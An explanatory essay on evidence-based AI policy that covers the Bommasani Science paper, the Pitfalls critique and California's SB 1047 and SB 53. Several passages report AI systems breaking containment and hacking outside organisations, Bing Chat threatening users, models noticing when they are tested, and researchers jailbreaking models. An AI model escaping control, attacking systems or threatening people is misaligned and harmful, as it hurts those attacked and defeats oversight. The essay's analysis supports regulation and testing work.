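# Evidence-based AI policy: the proposal of Bommasani and colleagues and its critics

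## How the dispute over evidence and AI rules began

Evidence-based AI policy is the idea that governments should base their rules for artificial intelligence on scientific evidence about what AI systems can do, what harm they cause and which remedies work. Almost nobody in the debate rejects this general idea. People disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is still limited, especially whether they may impose binding rules on AI companies before researchers have shown that a danger is real.

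In July 2025, twenty scholars led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University set out a programme for evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science* (the Science paper). The best-known critique of the idea, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), appeared earlier. It replied to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (the 2024 statement), a shorter text that Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published in September 2024, during a fight over a Californian bill.

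### What counts as evidence

Evidence-based policy is modelled on medicine. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients at random to a treatment or a comparison group, so that only the treatment or chance can explain a difference in how the groups fare. Expert panels then grade the certainty of the evidence from all the trials and observational studies taken together. The widely used GRADE system has four levels, from high to very low. The panel decides separately how strongly to recommend a treatment, because that also depends on how its benefits compare with its harms and costs.

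Economic policymakers accept looser evidence. They use theory and forecasts as well as data, and a central bank will raise interest rates before expected inflation arrives. Nobody can run a controlled trial of a catastrophe, so anyone who asks for evidence-based AI policy has to say which of these traditions they mean.

The phrase also appears in an American law, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which Donald Trump signed in 2019 with support from both parties. It requires federal agencies to draw up plans for building evidence, share nonsensitive data with researchers and appoint an officer to oversee the evaluation of their programmes. These are all duties to improve what is known, and the Act sets no level of proof that an agency must reach before taking action. Much of the argument over AI depends on this difference, because "evidence-based" can mean either that a rule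 needs enough evidence to justify it or that the government has a duty to gather evidence.

Deciding how much evidence to require before regulating AI is hard because of what people in the field call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting also carries risks. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that delay "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities were to jump suddenly.

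Marginal risk, a term used throughout the debate, is the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner a recipe that a quick web search would also have found, its marginal risk for that crime is close to zero, even if the answer is alarming.

### California's SB 1047

The argument became political in the summer of 2024, over a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a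 weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The final text included a marginal-risk test, under which harm did not count as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

Some months later, Casper and colleagues distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which concerns how they do it and typically requires them to test, document and report. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. SB 1047 combined a substantive ban on releasing dangerous models with protocols, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections, which were mostly process regulation.

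Zoe Lofgren, a Californian Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, argued in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, while discrimination and misinformation were already doing damage (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In a footnote to the claim, she cited work on open models by Sayash Kapoor, who has also written with Bommasani. Politicians were therefore citing academic work on AI risk in their letters before the academics issued their own statement.

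Lofgren also doubted the remedy. She wrote that there were no standardised tests yet that developers could use to determine with confidence whether a model might cause critical harm, and that the bill based legal liability on guidance that did not exist. This objection is separate from the one about mass casualties, because a danger can be well established even if the tests for it are poor, and good tests can exist for a danger that is not well established.

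Eight days later Lofgren and seven other Californian House Democrats, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, made the same case in a joint letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. They wrote that the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Casper and colleagues credit the "little scientific evidence" line to this letter, but Lofgren had already used it in her letter to Wiener.

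The legislature then amended the bill, and Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that they still saw "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law". But they supported the whistleblower protections and welcomed the new public reporting duties, because reporting would reveal more about frontier systems and "their true risks". They did not ask for evidence to justify these process rules, though they wanted strong evidence for the bill's restrictions.

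Supporters of SB 1047 thought the case for it was already good enough. On the day of Lofgren's first letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and pointed to severe risks from the next generation of AI.

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He mainly objected to the bill's compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. He argued that such a threshold would put strict standards on large models doing trivial jobs and miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

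The veto message does not really demand proof of harm, although Casper and colleagues come close to reading it that way when they group Newsom with Lofgren as objecting to risks that nobody had observed. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected to the lack of "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a study of where the technology is heading. That is much closer to an economist's forecast than to a clinical trial. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any implication that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence and complained that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

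### An investor's case for a strict standard

Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the bluntest defence of a high bar. He had been one of the most forceful opponents of SB 1047, and as a technology investor he has a stake in how governments regulate AI. He acknowledged this at a conference in December 2024: "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*).

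Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, proposes that governments depart from the existing regulatory regime only once they understand "the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He reasons that AI systems are computer systems and that decades of policy on computer crime and security already apply to them. In his account, governments had to change course when the early internet brought a new kind of danger, such as self-spreading worms, but new rules introduced without such a danger did nothing or made security worse. His example is the attempt to put backdoors into phones and encryption.

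He adds that people who predict harm from AI have a poor record. Many called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, yet by 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years and, in his view, had barely changed the threats people face. Others expected deepfakes to skew that year's presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example. Meanwhile, AI was already improving driving and medical diagnosis, so a rule that slows it down would delay those benefits, even if the rule looks cautious.

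The point about failed predictions has some force. A legislature that had restricted every model at GPT-2's level would have given up a great deal for very little. But Casado's claim in the essay that AI "appears to be tremendously safe" conflicts with his claim that discussion of marginal risk still rests on "research questions and hypotheticals", because nobody can say that the marginal risk is small if it has not been measured.

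Casado also defines marginal risk in an unusual way. The academics treat it as an amount, large or small, that researchers can try to estimate for each kind of harm, while he defines it as "a new class of risk" that calls for a "paradigmatic shift in policy". If voice cloning makes telephone fraud cheaper and more convincing, AI has added marginal risk in the academics' sense, but it may have added none in Casado's, because fraud is an old crime that the law already covers. His definition is therefore much stricter, which readers could easily miss because both camps use the same term.

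### The 2024 statement

Casado presented his approach as one that leading AI academics had already proposed. His views and theirs did overlap in part. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the 2024 statement, appeared beside him at the December conference and spoke of "a madness about AI regulation". Brice reports that Song counted 120 federal proposals in a year and 600 more across 45 states, and considered such measures rushed. However, the statement proposes considerably more than Casado does.

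The proposal's seventeen authors, including Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan, dated it 24 September 2024, when SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision. They took no side on the bill, but cited the dispute over it as a sign that researchers disagreed about what evidence to base policy on. They presented their approach as a middle course between strong regulation to address extreme risks and no regulation.

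The critics objected to the claim that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", "the evidence of the associated AI risks should ...". Bommasani and colleagues, who made the claim, feared that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They did not explain how high the standard should be or what makes a policy highly committal. A ban on releasing a model surely qualifies, while a duty to register one with a government office probably does not.

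The rest of the statement sets out five priorities, mostly about getting more evidence. The authors wanted a better understanding of AI risks, from discrimination and scams to biosecurity and extreme risks, with studies that measure marginal risk. They also wanted more transparency from developers, and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. The US executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act both used compute thresholds, but the authors said there was "no solid evidence behind these numbers".

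Their third priority was an early warning system, which would combine laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with reports of misuse after release. Unlike Casado, they expected much more capable and more dangerous models to arrive soon. The other two priorities were to develop technical and social defences, such as better computer security, and to rebuild trust within a divided research community.

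To get there, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a series of meetings with four milestones:

1. a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm;
2. research on AI's marginal risk for each of them;
3. a taxonomy of possible policy responses;
4. a blueprint that matches responses to conditions.

The blueprint is the most original part. It would list conditions that might arise, such as a specific capability in a model or a specific harm in the world, and pair each with a candidate response. One entry might require a developer to restrict access to a model if tests show that it gives novices real help with a biological weapon. The scheme is attractive because two people who disagree about whether that will ever happen could still agree on the entry. But they would also have to agree on which test results count, which is the same question about evidentiary standards in a smaller and perhaps more manageable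 form. The statement contains no worked entry showing how to answer that question.

### From the statement to the Science paper

The Pitfalls paper came before the Science paper, and in it Casper and his co-authors quoted and criticised the 2024 statement. Readers who come to the debate through the Science paper can easily mistake the Pitfalls paper for a reply to it.

- **24 September 2024:** Bommasani and sixteen co-authors issue the 2024 statement. Five days later comes the veto, and on the same day, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), Newsom enlists Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to help design guardrails for the state.
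- **February 2025:** Casper and colleagues publish the Pitfalls paper, which argues that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass process regulation now. They revise it in September.
- **17 June 2025:** The California Governor's Office (2025) releases the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, the work of the group Newsom had convened. A narrower successor to SB 1047, built around disclosure, becomes law that September.
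- **31 July 2025:** The Science paper appears. Its twenty authors include all seventeen from the 2024 statement, together with Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer, and they now call on policymakers to speed up the production of evidence as well as to use it.

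## What the Science paper proposes

In the three-page Science paper, Bommasani and his co-authors ask how evidence should inform AI policy, what state the evidence is in, and how policy can help produce more of it faster. The last question takes up more than half of the text, and all six recommendations address it. Bommasani said the point was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence" in an interview for *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), which his own institute, Stanford HAI, published the same day as the paper.

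### Which evidence should count

Bommasani and colleagues ask for evidence that is both credible and actionable, without choosing between medicine's standard of proof and the looser one of economics. They never define "actionable", though they seem to mean evidence that helps a government decide where to step in. Suppose a study found that a new model answers questions about dangerous viruses better than the last one. The study could be sound, and a legislator could still have no idea what to do. It would help much more to know whether novices get further with the model than with a search engine, and at which step.

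That comparison measures marginal risk. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to focus on marginal risk because it can help them find new dangers and ways to deal with them. The comparison works well when an older tool does roughly the same job as the AI. It is much harder to apply to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, because search engines don't do this and so provide no baseline.

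Bommasani and colleagues also distinguish certifying evidence (deciding whether a finding is credible) from synthesising it (weighing many findings that may conflict). They consider both immature in AI. Their best example is the International AI Safety Report, whose 96 experts include a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. Its writers accept work that has not been peer reviewed and judge sources by their originality, their impact and their openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. This test is looser than medicine's GRADE system, because an original and influential study can still be wrong.

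### Present harms and partly evidenced risks

Drawing on that report, the Science paper sorts AI risks into two groups. Scams, nonconsensual intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material, unreliable output, bias and privacy violations already cause harm. Bommasani and colleagues find only partial evidence, "though possibly increasing", for large labour-market effects, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Experts make very different predictions about this second group, which the paper treats as a reason to gather more evidence.

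Part of this sorting already looks dated, because it is now hard to call autonomous hacking a matter of expert prediction. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI system had, on its own, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, 2026). Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that research models had got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that previously hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns". Scott Singer, the lead writer, also co-wrote the Science paper. The incidents were far from catastrophic, and they provide little evidence about biological attacks or jobs.

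### The laws passed since

Three American states have passed laws that overlap with the recommendations. The first, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. Like SB 1047, the law includes a marginal-risk test.

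The legislature's findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which are all the risks that the Science paper lists as partly evidenced except those to the labour market. Most of the harms that the paper treats as well established fall outside the law. CalMatters (2025) reported complaints that it does not cover disinformation, racism and sexism, or the systems that governments use to profile people. Other Californian laws deal with deepfakes, fraud and privacy (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Still, SB 53 would be an odd law if legislators should always address better-evidenced risks first. It makes more sense as a way to obtain evidence, which is how Singer and colleagues defend it.

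New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, they cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The New York act requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. At the federal level, companies began adopting a self-regulatory framework laid out by President Trump in autumn 2026, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

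### Testing before release

The paper first recommends that policymakers give developers incentives to evaluate models before releasing them, with help from trusted outsiders. Many leading companies had already promised such tests in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and some had published results on bioweapons. The paper gives the example of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had raised their own ratings of bioweapons risk. But it also cites press reports that companies were cutting testing time in the rush to release models.

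Bommasani and colleagues also propose that developers and outside testers disclose how the testing was done, including who paid for it, whether the testers were free to publish bad results, how much time and access they had, and what the developer did with the findings.

SB 53 does part of what the paper proposes. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it need not use any. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribes no standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act is stricter because it requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods.

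California may soon go further. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent bodies that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November 2026 the state also recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, though this is not yet law. Alondra Nelson, another author of the Science paper, was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the Trump administration has a framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release, but that "almost nobody knows what's actually in it". Testing under such a framework may inform officials, but it gives nobody else evidence they can use.

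Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their work with outside evaluators, as Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports. The argument of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is that letting evaluators in does not by itself produce results that anyone can use. Three of the reasons for thinking so appear in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026):

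- Serious problems can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.
- Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. Its business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

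Independence is a separate problem. The Federation of American Scientists writes in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest "entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". The Science paper's disclosure rule would not end this arrangement, but it would let readers see it and discount the results accordingly. An international network of government AI institutes has published advice on reporting evaluations, including *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, Canada's industry ministry, but this is only guidance on best practice. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even flawed tests are worth having, because the common alternative is to make policy with no evidence.

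### Publishing what companies know

The second recommendation is to make major AI companies disclose their safety frameworks and test results, because companies hold most of the information about their models. The paper illustrates this with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that Bommasani and Percy Liang also work on. Its 2024 edition rated 14 AI companies, and most scored poorly on telling the public how they reduce risk. Bommasani and colleagues want disclosure to the public as well as to governments, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. They also want the rules to be proportionate, with a process for updating the criteria for who must comply.

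SB 53 follows this quite closely. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and explain any material change within 30 days. They may not make materially false statements about the framework, and each violation can cost them up to $1 million. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review every year whether the definitions still cover the right companies and models.

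The law is weaker on public access. The public can generally see companies' plans and summaries, but companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and California's public records law exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models, and whistleblower reports. Bommasani and colleagues accept that some of this secrecy has good security reasons. But an episode from September 2026 supports their case for openness. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 by releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. The group could make that accusation only because the commitment was public.

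Companies showed little sign of becoming more open voluntarily before the law took effect. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because they had introduced new indicators and rated some companies for the first time.

### Monitoring after release

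Laboratory tests cannot show what happens once millions of people use a system, and companies were least transparent about this in the 2024 index. Anthropic publishes statistics on how people use its models at work, but does so voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm, modelled on the US database of cyber incidents, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs under a 2022 law. They complain that AI has no precise standards for who must report, what counts as an adverse event and who must be told.

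SB 53 answers all three. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The difficulty is the definition of an incident, which requires death or bodily injury, harm on the scale the law defines as catastrophic, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

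When OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, the state said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars will usually fall below it. The reporting system therefore missed the most informative incident of its first year. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general subpoenaed information and in November sued the company over its lack of safeguards. The state's November recommendations include wider incident reporting.

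SB 53's reporting has produced no published results so far. The portal is open, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the office's first annual summary of anonymised totals is due only from 1 January 2027. Until then the public has counts such as the record 362 AI incidents in 2025 given in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Such counts may rise partly because the people who report incidents are paying more attention.

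SB 53 requires no data on ordinary use either. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the Science paper, and two colleagues have since argued that the US government could do more without new legislation, because existing laws on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already authorize continuing evaluation of AI systems (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026).

### Legal protection for outside researchers

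To test whether criminals could misuse a model, researchers often have to jailbreak it, which means getting around the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. This breaks the standard terms of service, so a company may ban or sue them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, a review of seven companies' policies, adds that many companies block requests and limit their models' functions in ways that stop researchers from finding problems.

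Bommasani and colleagues support a safe harbor that would protect researchers from legal liability if they follow agreed rules and disclose flaws responsibly. In a 2024 open letter, about 350 researchers and advocates called for one modeled on similar protections in cybersecurity. Of the six recommendations, this may be the cheapest for governments, since it requires no new agency and imposes no reporting duties on companies. Yet California's SB 53 contains no safe harbor. Its whistleblower provisions protect only those employees of a developer whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an academic in California who jailbreaks a model still depends on the company's goodwill.

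### Defences outside the model

The fifth recommendation is to prioritise well-evidenced interventions, many of which don't involve the model. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon with an AI system's help must still buy materials, so a government can also intervene with the suppliers. Likewise, disinformation has to spread through social networks, and hackers need insecure software. Bommasani and colleagues call for defence in depth, in which several such interventions back each other up.

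These measures also reduce dangers that existed before AI. Better-secured software is worth having even if AI's marginal risk turns out to be small, so a government need not settle that question first. However, the paper mostly gives evidence that current defences are poor, citing experts who consider today's cybersecurity practices insufficient. It offers no comparable evidence that a particular remedy, such as supplier screening, works well.

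The recent frontier AI laws do little in this area. SB 53 imposes duties on AI developers but not on suppliers of biological materials. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still called resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI risk in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

### Scientific consensus

Finally, Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to help researchers reach agreement, or at least identify where they disagree. They note that nobody knows how far experts agree on basic matters, such as what evidence would show that frontier models add to the risk of bioweapons. They point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose reports underlie international climate policy, and to a UN advisory group's proposal for a similar panel on AI.

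The UN General Assembly created that panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It can inform governments but cannot bind them. That autumn, Bommasani wrote that the panel's exact function was unclear and that remarks by Trump at the UN might have jeopardized its role.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues for another candidate to lead consensus-building: NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew over 16,000 people in 2024. He thinks that the International AI Safety Report should stick to synthesis, which already occupies more than a hundred people for months, and that the governments' AI summits are too political. At the 2023 summit, the American vice president spoke of threats to humanity as a whole; in 2025, her successor said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

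The proposed method comes from the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and working groups then reach agreement through discussion, without voting. Where they can't agree, they state their uncertainty on a fixed scale of likelihoods and can record dissent. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. For NeurIPS, Bommasani proposes modest trials: a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with opinion surveys before and after the conference.

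His best example of a question for such a process is which model evaluations to trust. The EU's AI Act requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what that is. He answers the objection that the field is too divided by arguing that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people with opposite views on AI risk can still agree on how to measure it. That seems right for evaluations. He concedes that the industry helps fund NeurIPS and has an interest in AI policy, but he trusts procedures like peer review's conflict-of-interest rules to contain the problem.

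A more serious difficulty is that the IPCC's search for consensus, critics say, leads it to favour quantified expected outcomes and play down extreme possibilities. Bommasani acknowledges this and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus process might therefore be least useful for the risks that started the argument over SB 1047.

### A new research organisation

On 10 November 2026, Bommasani, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor announced a non-profit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They think many AI company chiefs and some of the industry's harshest critics wrongly believe that superintelligence would overcome these human and organisational obstacles. They also reject the opposite tendency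 to treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, they want to ask how trials could become faster.

Through STABL, Kapoor and colleagues will produce evidence themselves as well as asking governments to obtain it. They plan to measure particular benefits and harms, study labour market disruption and look for ways to make society more resilient. Their first project concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Most tests of progress towards it use tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has improved very fast. STABL plans to test agents on long, open-ended work. In the first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers written by frontier agents. The three founders intend to repeat the tests regularly with newer models, which is necessary because a negative result about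 AI capabilities can go out of date within months.

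## The critics' case and how far the Science paper answers it

Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable, but they object to using "not evidence-based" as a reason to postpone rules on transparency and accountability. Suppose a state asks AI companies to reveal what they know about their models, and opponents reply that nobody has shown the models to be dangerous. If the opponents win, the information that could show such danger stays inside the companies.

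Besides responding to Lofgren, Newsom, Casado and the signatories of the 2024 statement, the critics quote Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, who said there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Lofgren, by contrast, thought discrimination was already doing damage. So people can use the demand for evidence to oppose action on present harms as well as hypothetical ones, depending on who decides how much evidence is enough.

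### Why the available evidence may mislead

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that relies on existing evidence will neglect certain problems, even if every researcher is honest. One reason is that companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing chatbot that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Nobody was harmed, and Microsoft patched the problem, but it never published a report on what had gone wrong. Such a report could have helped other researchers avoid the same behaviour in more powerful systems.

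Some effects are also much harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make harmful statements about a demographic group, and testers can easily check the result. Subtler prejudice in the concepts a model associates with a group survives this training and is harder to find. Standard tests may not help, because many tests meant to measure harmlessness turn out to reflect a model's general capabilities.

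Rare disasters are a further problem. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it was destroyed during its tenth launch, in 1986. The example is slightly awkward for the critics, because engineers did have safety warnings, which people neglected after the run of successes. The problem was more a failure to use evidence than a lack of it. Still, nine successful flights were little evidence that the tenth would be safe, and Casado's remark that AI "appears to be tremendously safe" relies on a similar record.

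The critics also argue that because White and Asian English-speaking men from a handful of countries dominate the field, tests for unfairness tend to reflect Western arguments about race and gender and can miss caste discrimination in India. A review of 100 influential machine learning papers found that researchers overwhelmingly valued technical performance. Only two percent of the papers mentioned any negative potential, as Hiscott (2025) notes in *Smokescreen*, an essay that largely sides with the critics. But the papers in the review date from 2008 to 2019, so it is weak evidence about AI research today.

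Finally, much of the research funding comes from companies that regulation would affect. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those working on ethics, had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken its funding. "At some point" is a loose test, and a grant from ten years ago does not make a finding false. But these ties are a good reason to want some evidence that the industry has not paid for.

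### Tobacco and fossil fuels

According to Casper and colleagues, industries facing regulation have repeatedly followed a "Deny and Delay Playbook". In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies promoted biased science and insisted that it was too early to act. The critics ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations that call for better evidence: a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action, and the letter that Lofgren and her colleagues sent to Newsom about SB 1047.

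The three are hard to tell apart, but this proves less than it seems to, because people who ask for evidence sound much the same whether or not good evidence already exists. Good evidence did exist for tobacco and fossil fuels, but nobody has documented an AI catastrophe. The Science paper uses the same two precedents, citing "documented tobacco-related harms" and oil companies' internal reports that anticipated severe damage from climate change. The internal reports are the better parallel, because AI companies also know things about their products that the public does not. That parallel supports a duty to disclose much more than it supports a ban.

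Hiscott points out that the analogy is also weak because some leading figures in AI publicise the risks of their own technology. She offers the cynical explanation that by stressing the dangers, they present themselves as the only people who can solve the problem, and regulators then rely on them for guidance. This is possible, but hard to test, because a sincerely worried executive would say the same things in public.

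### What businesses cite to regulators

If AI companies were copying the tobacco industry, they might be expected to flood regulators with research that suits them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) looks for signs of this in public comments, the written submissions anyone can send when a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, copies from mass campaigns and some others. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand, and compared different kinds of commenter, controlling for comment length.

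Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, though more than private individuals. In documents of equal length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves either. Over half of the commenters did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and that group included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities. In Tran and colleagues' figures, about 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities. These figures do not support the statement in their discussion that business commenters refer to their own research most often. However, businesses' self-citations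 were more often to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed (64%, compared with 39% for universities).

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators with information. This does not address most of the Pitfalls paper's claim, which is mainly about how companies influence the production of research, and companies can also reach officials through lobbying and testimony in Congress. The study is evidence against a simple version of the tobacco story, at least for public comments.

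They also make a bolder suggestion, citing the Pitfalls paper, that industry calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, since businesses supply so little evidence themselves. The data cannot show this, because the study does not establish that the businesses making those calls are the ones that cite little, and it covers businesses in general, not just AI developers. Firms may also leave sourced arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal material at over three times the businesses' rate.

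### Ignorance as a reason to regulate

The main argument of the Pitfalls paper would hold even if the evidence were unbiased. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think "the exact opposite applies" to process regulation. The less a government knows about the risks, the more it gains from making developers look for them and report what they find. An unnecessary reporting duty also does less harm than an unnecessary ban, because it wastes some companies' time rather than depriving people of whatever the banned system would have done for them.

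They propose fifteen objectives, none of which depends on a view about which AI risks are real. Nine would make developers put things in writing:

- registration of their most advanced systems, with basic information about each;
- risk assessments, both their own and an independent party's, and plans for reducing the risks;
- reports on use and effects after release;
- records of security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures.

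Another would give authorities these documents in full and the public redacted versions, and another would let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of rival developers. The other four are a government institute to study AI risks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports and labels on AI-generated content.

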